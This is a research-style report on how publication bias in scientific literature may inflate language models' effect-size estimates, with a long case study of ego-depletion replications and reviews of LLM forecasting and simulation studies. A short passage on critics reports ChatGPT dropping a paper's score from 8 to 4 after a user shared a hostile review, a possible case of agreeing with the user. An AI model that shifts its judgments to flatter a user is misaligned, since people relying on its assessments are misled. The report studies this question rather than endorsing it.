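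Labelling the text a bias-corrected meta-analysis works for nudges because a corrected estimate has already been published. For a topic without one, the model can still write that PET-PEESE reduced the effect and give a plausible smaller number with a confidence interval, but it has fitted no regression and has no standard errors to fit one to. At best it can apply a typical reduction. The corrections in this report range from 37% for cognitive-behavioural therapy to 64% for the behaviour-change studies and 91% for nudges, so an average reduction would be badly wrong for at least one of the three.

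Critics are more likely to correct a literature they already distrust, so even a predictor that had learned these discounts perfectly would apply too large a discount to an ordinary topic. A user who has the studies can avoid this problem by giving the model their effects and standard errors and having it run the regression in code. The answer is then a calculation from the data instead of a prediction of what a document would say.

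## Replication studies and critical commentary: ego depletion

Psychologists have used both bias corrections and replication studies to examine ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that shrinks with use. Their estimates of the effect's size range from 0.69 to below zero, depending largely on the kind of document.

### An effect of 0.62

*Ego depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998) reported four experiments. In one, people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of tempting chocolates gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles than people who had not had to resist anything. In another, people who had suppressed their emotions did worse at anagrams afterwards. Later studies mostly kept this design. Some participants start with a task that demands self-control and the rest with an easier version, then everyone does another demanding task, and researchers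 compare the scores.

In 2010 the health psychologist Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 such tests from 83 studies and obtained d = 0.62. Carter and McCullough then reanalysed the data and, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, concluded that the effect did not differ meaningfully from zero after they corrected for small-study effects and publication bias. *Cognitive Reserve?* reports that one of their corrections, the PET regression from the previous section, gave a negative estimate.

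### Four large replications

The correction prompted Hagger to test the effect on new participants. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, a registered report, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) ran one computerized experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. In the tiring task, participants saw words on a screen and had to respond to the letter "e" only when certain rules allowed it.

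The combined effect was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, contrasts this with 0.69 in the 2014 study that the laboratories copied. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, point out that all but one of the teams had predicted an effect, so they had not set out to debunk it.

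*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) reports a test in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people. The tiring task was the Stroop test, in which participants name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. The effect size was 0.10, which was statistically significant. It rose to 0.16 after excluding participants who might have been answering at random.

Kathleen Vohs, a defender of the theory, led the largest test, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). Her team asked specialists to propose tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how effective and practical each would be. Of the 36 laboratories, 20 had people cross out the letter "e" in printed text and then measured how long they persisted at unsolvable puzzles. The other 16 had people write a story, with or without difficult instructions,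 and then answer questions that called for careful estimation.

Independent analysts ran the planned tests before Vohs and Schmeichel saw the data. The planned exclusions removed 30% of the 3,531 participants, and the effect among the rest was 0.06 and not significant. The data were four times as likely under no effect as under an effect of around 0.30. With all participants included, the effect was 0.08 and significant.

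In their full samples, these three replications found an average effect of about 0.07, weighted by number of participants. If they all measured the same effect, the standard error would be about 2/√7,447, or 0.02, so the effect is probably tiny but not exactly zero.

Selective publication can make a true effect of 0.07 look like 0.62. With 30 people per group, an estimate must exceed 0.51 to be significant, and the estimates that exceed it average 0.61. But only about one experiment in 22 would produce such an estimate. If unpublished failures were the whole explanation, 198 significant tests would imply more than 4,000 missing ones, which is hard to believe. P-hacking can produce the same results with far fewer experiments, so it probably contributed, and some of the true effects may have been larger.

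The fourth replication did find a sizeable effect. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, suspected that earlier tasks had been too mild. Their participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding test of eye control, looking away from a signal instead of towards it, and then did a task that required them to hold back responses. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was 0.31 to 0.35 and hardly varied between samples.

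### The dispute over the task

Baumeister and Vohs replied to the 23-laboratory study that its task might not have tired anyone. Baumeister had passed the task on to the organizers, but only, they wrote, after the project's rules had excluded every procedure he first suggested. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected more specifically that the replication kept only the complicated rules of the original letter task. In the original, participants also had to break a habit they had just formed of crossing out every "e", and the text was hard to read.

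Hagger and Chatzisarantis replied that earlier studies had reported depletion without the habit-forming stage and with tasks of similar length. Neuroskeptic doubted that Baumeister and Vohs would have questioned the task if the result had been positive. Vohs's own study later weakened the objection, because it used tasks proposed by specialists and still found a similarly small effect. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, nevertheless argued that Vohs's study did not settle whether ego depletion exists.

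Commentators also emphasized different numbers from the same data. Sripada and colleagues, who had run the 2014 study, stressed the English-speaking laboratories, where the effect was 0.14 and they saw a trend towards significance. Hagger and Chatzisarantis called that effect trivial and calculated that a study would need 1,750 participants to detect it reliably, even with a lenient threshold of p = 0.10.

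Researchers still disagree about ego depletion after the 2025 result. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister argues that the result should settle the case and that the effect is medium or large when researchers test it properly. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, the psychologist Inzlicht finds the data about as convincing as psychology gets but thinks they show ordinary mental fatigue. The theory had claimed that a few minutes of restraint were enough, so he thinks the new result doesn't rescue the studies that used brief tasks. The disagreement is partly about what the term means. In *Challenges to Ego-Depletion Research Go beyond the Replication Crisis*, Lurquin and Miyake (2017) had said researchers must address that problem before more replications could help much.

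| Document | Data | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Original study that the 23 laboratories copied | One experiment, 2014 | 0.69 |
| Meta-analysis, uncorrected | 198 published tests | 0.62 |
| Meta-analysis, corrected | The same tests | About zero or negative |
| Hagger and colleagues | 23 laboratories | 0.04 |
| Comment by Sripada and colleagues | English-speaking laboratories only | 0.14 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 laboratories | 0.10 to 0.16 |
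| Vohs and colleagues | 36 laboratories | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| Dang and colleagues | 14 samples, 30–40 minute task | 0.31 to 0.35 |

This spread comes partly from bias and partly from a change in the treatment. A prompt for a replication of "ego depletion" will probably produce an estimate near 0.04, because the 2016 study is so well known. That estimate suits a short laboratory task but not half an hour of hard mental work. The user can avoid the confusion by stating the task and its length in the prompt, though a model has had less text to learn the 2025 figure from.

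Ordinary articles still treat the effect as established. *Social media ostracism and creativity* leaves the failed replications out of its background account of the theory. *The effect of ego-depletion on college students' deceptive behavior* (Ren, Ning and colleagues, 2025) builds on the theory with experiments on 120 and 150 students, or 30 and 25 per combination of conditions. *Dead Science Walking* uses ego depletion to illustrate a risk for automated research systems. A system that retrieved only the older literature would find a coherent, positive story and might propose new interventions based on it.

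### Which claims researchers replicate

Ego depletion did worse than the typical finding that researchers have tried to replicate. In the Open Science Collaboration's project (2015), 97% of the original psychology studies had reported a significant result, compared with 36% of the replications, and the replication effects were about half as large as the originals.

The largest recent project is SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging success, with a median of 49.3%. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, reports that the rates were similar across fields,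 from economics to education and sociology.

A failed replication doesn't necessarily mean there is no effect. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies like those in SCORE and found that one original and one replication often provide too little information for a verdict. The reanalysis combined each pair and corrected the original for bias, which gave estimates much closer to the replication. These estimates still excluded a zero effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, depending on the method. A text predictor that learned mainly from verdicts such as "failed to replicate" would therefore predict zero too often.

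The success rate also depends on which claims researchers choose to replicate. Baumeister and colleagues counted 36 multi-laboratory replications in social psychology up to 2022, of which only four succeeded. Such projects need many volunteers, so they tend to test famous claims, often ones already in doubt. Ego depletion was famous, and the bias-corrected meta-analyses had raised doubts about it that prompted the 2016 replication.

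Cost also affects the choice and can change the treatment itself. Baumeister explains that laboratories usually compensate participants by the half hour, so a session that runs slightly over costs twice as much. Organizers therefore prefer short computer tasks, which are poorly suited to studying exhaustion. He blames this preference for many of the 32 failures and notes that the few successes mostly involved live interaction between people. Doubtful original findings would also explain the failures, and the number of failures alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

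Replicators seldom repeat null results. SCORE tested only positive claims, and Tyner and colleagues note that some decline was to be expected for that reason. Replications therefore correct effects that chance made too large more often than effects that chance hid. As a result, the label "replication" will mostly lower a model's estimates, including for claims whose published estimate is already too low. Replicators' preference for doubted claims adds a composition effect, as in the earlier invented example, where the replication reports led to a prediction of 0.08.

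If nobody has replicated a specific claim, a model can again only reduce the published estimate by a typical amount. For ego depletion, halving the pooled effect of 0.62 gives about 0.30. Vohs and colleagues also treated 0.30 as plausible in their planned analysis, but they found an effect of 0.06.

Journals may also begin to prefer failed replications once a claim is in doubt. Baumeister says that reviewers rejected positive depletion results because they "knew" the effect was not real, and that an editor told one team to feature a null result and move the positive one to an online supplement. His description of that team fits the 36-laboratory study, but that study's abstract reports both results, starting with the one from the analysis planned in advance. Baumeister has an obvious stake, but a preference of this kind would bias estimates in ordinary replication articles downward, while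 registered replication reports are better protected against it.

### How well people and models foresee replications

If a model could tell which findings will replicate, it could discount each claim separately. Researchers can predict replication to some extent. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, had forecasters predict whether experiments from classic, well-cited articles would replicate. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds, so the price serves as an estimate of the probability of success.

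Sixteen of the 28 experiments (57%) replicated. The market forecast was 70% and the survey forecast was 65%, though with so few studies the gap could be chance. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.43 for the market and 0.26 for the survey, and the survey's confidence interval included zero. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting it.

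A paper's wording gives some information about whether its findings will replicate. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, in *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, collected 299 studies that other teams had tried to replicate, 42% of them successfully. A statistical model that used facts about each paper, such as its sample size, p-value and topic, reached an AUC of 0.696. Adding each paper's text raised the AUC to 0.725 and improved the forecast in 70% of random splits of the data.

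Descriptions of replicable studies tended to be detailed, complex and confident, while those of the non-replicable ones were vaguer and more positive, and often told a story in which a dilemma is resolved. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that authors have a hunch about how solid their results are and that it shows in their writing. If so, a language model could detect the same signal in the original paper. A user who imitates the style of a careful paper has no such hunch about the data, so the imitation adds confidence but no evidence.

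Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used language models as simulated participants instead of forecasters in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*. They took 14 text-based experiments from the Many Labs 2 replication project, nine of which had replicated with people, and had each of four models answer the questions 1,000 times per setup. They predicted that a study would replicate if the simulated answers showed a significant effect in the original direction.

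Their main result is an F1 score of 77% for the small open model Mistral 7B. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the model found. The score covers the 11 studies for which the model gave usable answers. Seven of these had replicated, so always predicting success would have scored 78%. The model did somewhat better on plain accuracy, with eight of 11 correct against seven for always predicting success. Saynova and colleagues stress that the models rarely reproduced effects that had failed with people. That finding is more useful, but it is based on five failed studies.

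Many of the simulated effect sizes were unusable. At low temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers less random, the simulated participants gave nearly identical answers. Because d is a difference divided by the standard deviation, this produced effects as large as 21.6, whereas none in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2. A user who samples continuations to estimate an effect should therefore take d from what each continuation reports, rather than compute it from the spread of the model's own answers.

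SCORE also tested automated forecasts on its replications. Zimmer (2026) reports in *The New York Times* that the forecasts were better than random but far from perfect, and quotes Tyner as calling their performance "still not that impressive". The newest models may do better.

### Critics publish the alarms

Critics may test many papers for "excess success", meaning more significant results than a paper's statistical power could plausibly produce, and write a comment only when the test flags a problem. Replication Index, Ulrich Schimmack's blog, describes this selection, which is the opposite of journals' preference for significant results. Each p-value remains valid, but the published comments are poor evidence of how common the problem is.

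Suppose a critic tests 100 papers, 20 of which have biased results, and the test flags half of the biased papers and 5% of the sound ones. The critic publishes 14 comments, four of them about sound papers, and nobody comments on the other 86 papers. If 82 of the papers were biased, the critic would publish about 42 comments, and only one would be mistaken. The 82% comes from Gregory Francis, who reported signs of excess success in about that share of eligible multi-study articles published in *Psychological Science* from 2009 to 2012. Schimmack adds that the right figure for preregistered studies is uncertain.

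Francis also criticized a 2023 article that reported seven preregistered experiments on whether crossing a visual boundary weakens the influence of an earlier number on a person's estimate. All seven results were significant, and he calculated the probability of that as 0.011. The authors replied that excess-success tests give false alarms when critics choose which articles to test, and they cited their complete reporting and a larger preregistered replication. Schimmack estimated the experiments' average power at 13%, but with a confidence interval from 5% to 57%. A model would describe the same seven results as weak evidence if it were continuing the critique and as a robust finding if it were continuing the reply.

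If a user picks one of the 100 papers at random and asks a text predictor to continue "Comment on" followed by its title, the predictor will allege a fault whether the paper is among the 20 or the 80, because every published comment alleges one. In the training text, a comment is evidence against a paper because somebody examined the paper and found a reason to write. The predictor's comment looks like the same evidence, but nobody has examined the paper.

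An assistant told to criticize a paper faces a similar pressure, since the instruction presupposes that there is something to criticize. In a small example from his blog, Schimmack had ChatGPT review a 2025 article arguing that low statistical power alone is no reason to dismiss a significant result. ChatGPT praised the article's rigor and gave it 8 out of 10, then lowered the score to 4 after he shared his own hostile review. The drop might be justified, because ChatGPT could have found the review's arguments convincing. But he did not show it an equally forceful defence of the article, so the exchange doesn't show whether ChatGPT was persuaded by good arguments or was agreeing with the user.

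Only one of the two experiments on prompted attitudes described earlier found a clear effect, which suggests that the strength of the pressure varies. Neither measured how often a model finds fault with sound work. A user can check this by giving the model the same critical prompt for several findings that have replicated well. If it objects to these as often and as firmly as to the paper in question, its objections are not evidence against that paper.

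## Tests on language models: are their estimates inflated, and do prompts correct them?

A perfect text predictor would repeat the inflated numbers in its training documents, but real models are imperfect, and most people use them after post-training. Two papers from 2026 argue that models inherit publication bias, but neither tests the claim on a model. Experiments comparing models' estimates with real results have found overstatements ranging from slight to twofold.

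### The argument that models inherit the bias

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan measures a literature's bias by its "null result gap", which is the share of its hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or that replicate. For psychology, Chauhan subtracts the Open Science Collaboration's 36% replication rate from a reported success rate of about 92%, which gives a gap of 0.56. Similar estimates give gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

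The 92% is how often psychology articles report success, while the 36% is how often a new experiment reached significance, which depends on its sample size as well as on whether the hypothesis was true. Under the formula used earlier for registered reports, with 90% power and a 5% false positive rate, a 36% success rate implies that 36% of the hypotheses were true (0.31 / 0.85), and the gap from the 92% stays at 0.56. With 50% power, 69% were true (0.31 / 0.45), and the gap shrinks to 0.23. Power may have been low, since replicators who choose their sample size from an inflated published effect will recruit too few people.

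Chauhan presents the gaps as order-of-magnitude estimates, and even exact gaps would describe the literature rather than a model's answers. To extend the estimates to AI systems, Chauhan multiplies three factors, for retrieving papers (1.4), writing about them (1.3) and reviewing the result automatically (1.2), and concludes that such a system could amplify the distortion 2.18 times. These factors are rounded estimates based on related research, not measurements of a working system. The 1.3, for instance, rests on evidence that models' summaries overgeneralized scientific claims in 26% to 73% of cases. That evidence concerns how broadly a summary states a claim, and we can infer little from it about whether a model would write 0.50 where the truth is 0.20.

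In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that a model trained mostly on positive results learns a picture of science in which most experiments succeed, but acknowledges that the paper does not test this empirically. In the main proposed experiment, researchers would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, show several models only what was known when each trial began, and ask for the probability of success. Lee expects the models to overestimate the chance of success for trials that failed.

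This design has two weaknesses. The trials are already complete, so a model may have memorized the famous failures, which would make its forecasts look less optimistic than they would be for new trials. And if the forecasts were too optimistic, publication bias would be only one possible reason. The forecasting contest CT Open avoids the first problem, but it scores accuracy, not optimism.

Lee also suggests a more direct test of the cause. Researchers would compare the share of positive results in journals with the success rate in trial registries for each of several medical subfields, then check whether models make larger errors where the two differ most. Errors caused by a general tendency to give hopeful answers should not follow that pattern.

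### Simulated survey respondents

The most prominent evidence of inflated estimates is a 2026 *Nature* study. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and two colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4, which is now several generations old, a description of an imaginary American, the text that participants in one condition had seen, and the survey questions, and asked how that person would respond. They then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict each experiment's effect.

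GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used a slightly different set of effects and found a correlation of 0.85, or 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. The *Nature* version also found high correlations for studies that were not public before the training cutoff, so GPT-4 was not simply reproducing results from its training data.

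But the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, as Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary. Correlation isn't affected by this kind of error. Predictions of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 correlate perfectly with real effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, even though each prediction is double the real effect.

The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 absorbed an inflated literature, even though original psychology studies also found effects roughly twice as large as their replications did. GPT-4 predicted individual people's answers rather than findings, and the researchers calculated the effects from those answers. The effects will be too large whenever simulated people react to a message more than real people do. Real respondents skim, misunderstand, or have opinions that a paragraph won't change, while a model processes every word of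 the message and may treat it as important because the prompt contains little else. A model trained on a completely unfiltered literature could overestimate effects for the same reason.

Publication bias might still contribute indirectly, because a model trained on many reports of successful persuasion may simulate people who are easy to persuade. To separate this from simple overreaction, researchers would need to ask the same model for both the published effect size and the simulated responses, then compare the two errors. The *Nature* study's archive included unpublished studies, which is an advantage for testing inflation because its real effects had probably not been filtered by publication.

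Simulations also find effects where people show none. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review research that uses models in place of participants. In the largest comparison they describe, Cui and colleagues simulated 156 randomly selected psychology and management studies. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Some of those effects may have been real but too small for the original sample to detect, and some may have come from simulated answers that varied too little, as Saynova and colleagues' did. Either way, the finding weakens the hint from Saynova and colleagues' five failed replications that simulations rarely produce effects that people don't show.

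The amount of inflation varies between models. In the preprint *LLMs in the Lab*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity generated whole datasets from the preregistrations of experiments on math reasoning and social judgment. All three got the direction of the effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size. Perplexity came closest to the human data.

### Forecasts from preregistrations

A genre prompt asks for a result, so asking models to forecast results is a closer test of it than asking them to simulate respondents. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the preregistration or analysis plan of a study and asked for the expected effect of each treatment on each outcome. The models had no web access, and the results first became public after the models' training cutoffs. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers,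 on subjects such as AI tutoring, job-search support and school phone bans.

The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecaster who always gave the average effect of the other papers. Vivalt also fitted a line relating the reported effects to the forecasts. The slope would be 1 if the forecasts were the right size on average, and 0.5 if they were all twice as large as the reported effects. For the papers released since May, it was 0.86 for Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5.

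So when one forecast was 0.10 higher than another, the reported effect was on average 0.086 to 0.090 higher. The forecasts may therefore overstate effects modestly, though far less than GPT-4's did. Even this may not be inflation, since random error in the forecasts also pulls the slope below 1.

The preregistrations may have helped, but Vivalt's models were also newer than GPT-4, the prompts asked for an average that allowed for uncertainty, and most of the studies were randomized trials in economics. Vivalt never gave the models the same study written up as a journal article, so nobody can tell which of these differences mattered.

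Vivalt tried two other prompts on the same questions. One told the model to consider the relevant literature as a reference class, and the other told it to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither improved accuracy systematically across models. These results are only indirect evidence about genre labels, because the prompts changed the model's reasoning instructions rather than the kind of document it was reading.

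The reported effects in this test may also be inflated. Vivalt drew 14,103 possible questions from 39 papers, matched 5,307 of them to a reported result, and kept 1,459 after further checks. If authors tended to leave out outcomes that showed no effect, forecasts that agree with the papers will be too high. This bias is probably weaker here than in journals, because nearly all the papers were working papers or reports that no journal had yet selected. Vivalt also suggests that the many randomized trials in the sample may limit selective reporting.

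### Prompts that tell a model to lower its estimate

If a model is too optimistic, the obvious fix is to warn it. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested a warning of this kind as part of a wider study of bias in models' probability estimates. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probability that the student passes and the probability that the student doesn't. The two answers should add up to 100. They scored each model by its average "skew",

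$$\text{skew} = P(\text{success}) - \left[100 - P(\text{failure})\right],$$

and called a model optimistic if the skew was positive. By this measure 14 of 16 models were optimistic, with skews from 4.2 to 16.6 points, and only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic. When a scenario stated the true rate, every model repeated it and the skew was zero.

Removing the brackets turns the score into P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which treats the two probabilities alike and so doesn't measure optimism in the usual sense. A model that answers 70% for success and 40% for failure gets +10, and so does one that answers 40% for success and 70% for failure. An optimistic model whose answers are consistent, such as 80% for success and 20% for failure when the truth is 50%, gets zero. In Cho and Koshiyama's breakdown, Gemini Pro 3.1 counts as optimistic although its average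 answers were about 48% for success and about 56% for failure.

In these tests, most models overestimated the likelihood of whichever outcome the question named. This could inflate their estimates of effect sizes, because a prompt about a treatment usually names the benefit, but it isn't evidence of a general bias toward good outcomes.

The warning told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and asked it to correct for this. The average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. Cho and Koshiyama give the drop as 3.6 points, compare it with the model's skew of 10, and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. But the skew adds two answers together. If the average covers both kinds of question equally, a drop of 3.6 points in each would cut the skew by about 7 points, or 70%. The invented scenarios have no true answers, so there is no way to tell whether the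 lower estimates were more accurate.

Other details in the prompt mattered more than the warning. Adding one sentence of favorable context, such as a remark that the student had answered several practice questions correctly, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding an unfavorable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. The opening of a registered report contains many such sentences, about small samples, possible confounds and earlier failures. A model may treat them as facts about the case being estimated, so a long prompt in this genre can change an estimate without drawing on anything the model learned about registered reports.

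When a model has data to analyze, pressure in the prompt can raise or lower its estimates. In the merger simulation of *Intelligence Without Integrity*, prompts that pushed for a positive conclusion tended to raise the best models' estimates, and prompts that pushed for a negative one tended to lower them. On real studies, the text around the data seems to matter less. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* reports that Claude Opus 4.7's average estimate came within 0.05 of the original effect in 24% of studies when it had the whole paper and in 22% when it had only the abstract. A model that can calculate an answer depends less on the kind of document it is reading, but genre prompts are meant for cases where the model has nothing to calculate from.

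### Post-training can move estimates either way

Cho and Koshiyama also compared text predictors with the assistants developers had made from them. The two models in each of the eleven pairs differ only in post-training. The table gives the skew for five pairs.

| Model | Text predictor | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
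| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |

Post-training lowered the skew in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it in all four from Meta's Llama family. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness more and Qwen's rewarded truthfulness more, but they haven't tested this. The comparison is rough because the text predictors received instructions written for an assistant and didn't always answer them. The two largest Llama predictors gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time. Still, the shifts are large, and they show that post-training can change the numbers a model gives without changing what it learned from its training documents.

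This makes genre labels harder to judge in an assistant. Suppose the true effect is 0.20, and a text predictor writes 0.30 under a journal heading and 0.20 under a registered-report heading, so the registered-report label removes the bias. If post-training makes the model cautious and lowers every estimate by 0.10, the assistant gives 0.20 under the journal heading and 0.10 under the registered-report heading, and the label makes the estimate worse. If post-training raises every estimate by 0.10 instead, the assistant gives 0.40 and 0.30, and the label helps but leaves the estimate too high.

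In all three cases the model has learned the same thing about registered reports, and the label lowers the estimate by the same amount. Someone who tried the label only on the cautious assistant would conclude that models have learned nothing useful about registered reports. A label that works on one company's assistant may therefore fail on another's, or on the same company's next version.

### An experiment on the label alone

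As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that keeps the question fixed, changes only the genre label and compares the estimates with real results. The work described so far suggests how to build one.

Researchers could take their questions from preregistrations, as Vivalt did, and use only studies whose results came out after every tested model's training cutoff. They should choose the studies at registration and follow up all of them, asking the authors for any unpublished results. Otherwise the test could favor optimistic forecasts, as CT Open may. They should also remove early findings from the study descriptions. Five of Vivalt's 39 plans reported pilot results, and a plan for a study of nursing-home admissions gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points for three kinds of response.

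Every prompt would contain the same description and the same sample size, and would stop at the same unfinished sentence, such as "The estimated effect was d =". Only the heading would change:

| Heading | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | The model's ordinary estimate |
| "Journal Article" | Whether the usual genre raises the estimate |
| "Registered Report, Stage 2, accepted in principle" | The proposed remedy |
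| "Replication Report" or "Meta-Analysis, corrected for publication bias" | The remedy for questions with earlier studies |
| "Research Article, Print Edition, Layout B" | A placebo that adds words but says nothing about how the results reached print |
| "Certified Outcome Report, Stage 2" | An invented genre that sounds rigorous |

The invented genre is the more demanding control because no such documents exist, so a model can't have learned what effects they report. If "Certified Outcome Report" lowers the estimate as much as "Registered Report" does, the model is responding to the sober wording. This is a real risk, given how much methodological language changed the output of Pradhan and Goley's models.

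Trial registries need a separate comparison, in which researchers put the same empty results table under a registry heading and under a journal heading. The prompts should also be about equally long, because Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer descriptions.

Researchers should test each model both as a text predictor and after post-training, which limits them to models whose developers have released both versions. The post-trained assistant should do the task twice, once by continuing the document and once by answering a direct question about it. Researchers would have to count how often each version fails to give a number, and compare headings only on questions where every heading produced one. They would also have to repeat identical prompts to see how much the estimates vary by chance. In Vivalt's repeat runs, forecasts moved by an average of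 0.011 standard deviations for Astra and 0.040 for the older GPT-5.1, so a 0.02 shift after changing the heading would exceed the average chance variation for Astra but not for GPT-5.1.

To find out whether the label improves the estimates, researchers need the direction of the errors as well as their size. Let b be the amount by which the ordinary estimate overstates real results on average, and let δ be the amount by which the label lowers every estimate. The average squared error then falls by

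$$2\delta b - \delta^2 = \delta\,(2b - \delta).$$

If a model overstates effects by b and a label lowers its estimates by δ, the label makes the estimates more accurate when δ is less than 2b and less accurate when δ is more than 2b. For example, a model that overstates effects by 0.02 becomes less accurate if a label lowers its estimates by 0.05, because it then understates them by 0.03.

The formula also shows how many studies such a test needs. Suppose the label removes the overstatement exactly, so that δ = b and the squared error falls by b². From one study to the next, this improvement has a standard deviation of about 2bσ, where σ is the typical size of a forecast's error. To detect the improvement with 80% power, researchers need about

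$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 2b\sigma}{b^2}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{5.6\,\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

studies, if each contributes one effect. Astra's average squared error of 0.021 gives σ ≈ 0.145. If a model overstates effects by 0.10, as one that doubles a typical effect of 0.10 would, 66 studies are enough. If it overstates them by 0.02, about what Vivalt's slopes imply for a forecast of 0.14, the test needs around 1,650. Vivalt had 36, so a benefit that small would be very hard to demonstrate on the newest models.

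Testing whether the label changes the estimates at all is much easier. Comparing "Registered Report" with the two control headings requires no real results, so researchers could run thousands of questions at once and check the answers against real results only if the real genre lowers estimates more than the invented one does.

If it does, they could vary the sample size stated in the prompt, as described earlier, to test whether the label leads to fairer reporting or only makes the predictions more pessimistic or implies that the claim is a doubtful kind. Comparing medical subfields, as Lee did, would be a second check, because the label should have its largest effect where journals leave out the most failures.

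A genre label also has to do better than a simple discount. Researchers could estimate from earlier studies how much a model overstates effects and multiply every later forecast by the same factor, which would be about one half for GPT-4's doubled effects. This takes almost no effort and no knowledge of scientific genres. The label should also be compared with training a model directly on real outcomes. It is worth using only if it shrinks the estimates for claims that journals have inflated and leaves the others alone. The test should therefore include some treatments with large, well-established effects, because any label that lowers every estimate will look good on questions where most of the true effects are small.

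## How much of this text exists and what it covers

A genre label can do better than a simple discount only if the model has learned from enough documents of that genre. Registered reports make up only about one token in 225,000 of a modern pretraining corpus, even by a generous count. Trial registries and systematic reviews contain far more text, but much of it is in forms that web crawlers capture badly.

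### Counting the documents

Hardwicke and Ioannidis, in *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*, counted 91 completed registered reports in February 2018. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, counted 483, from 81 of the 295 journals that offered the format. The other 214 journals had not yet published one, so part of what a model learns about the genre comes from instructions to authors rather than from results.

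No newer total seems to exist. Krenzer, a Duke University researcher who is helping to build a database of registered reports, says they are hard to identify systematically. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a service that reviews them independently of journals, lists 211 records, some of which may be plans without results. Between the two counts above, the total grew by roughly 110 a year. If that pace has since quadrupled, there are now about 2,700. The publisher JMIR has another 967 articles labelled as registered reports, but it uses the label more loosely. An estimate of 5,000 in total is therefore generous.

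The total number of articles depends on the database. *The oligopoly of academic publishers persists in exclusive database* (2024) reports around 43 million articles from 1980 to 2021 in the selective Web of Science, and around 80 million each in the broader OpenAlex and Dimensions. Measured against 80 million articles, the 483 registered reports are about six in a million.

Registered reports date from 2013 and are used mostly in psychology, but they are rare even there. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* searched the titles and abstracts of about 58,600 articles from 12 journals and found 82 (0.14%) that used a phrase such as "registered report".

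Registries are much larger. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, reports over half a million entries on ClinicalTrials.gov and more than 100,000 on OSF Registries, where many social scientists post their preregistrations. Most of these documents contain no results. Hu and colleagues counted only 61,330 trials that had posted results by March 2024. Preregistrations never contain results, so a model can learn from them only what researchers expected to find.

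A preregistration may also have no matching published results. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a search for preregistered studies that used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Of 385 preregistrations and registered reports, 92 had led to a published paper, and 15 of those papers fully followed their plans. Some of the other studies were probably still under way.

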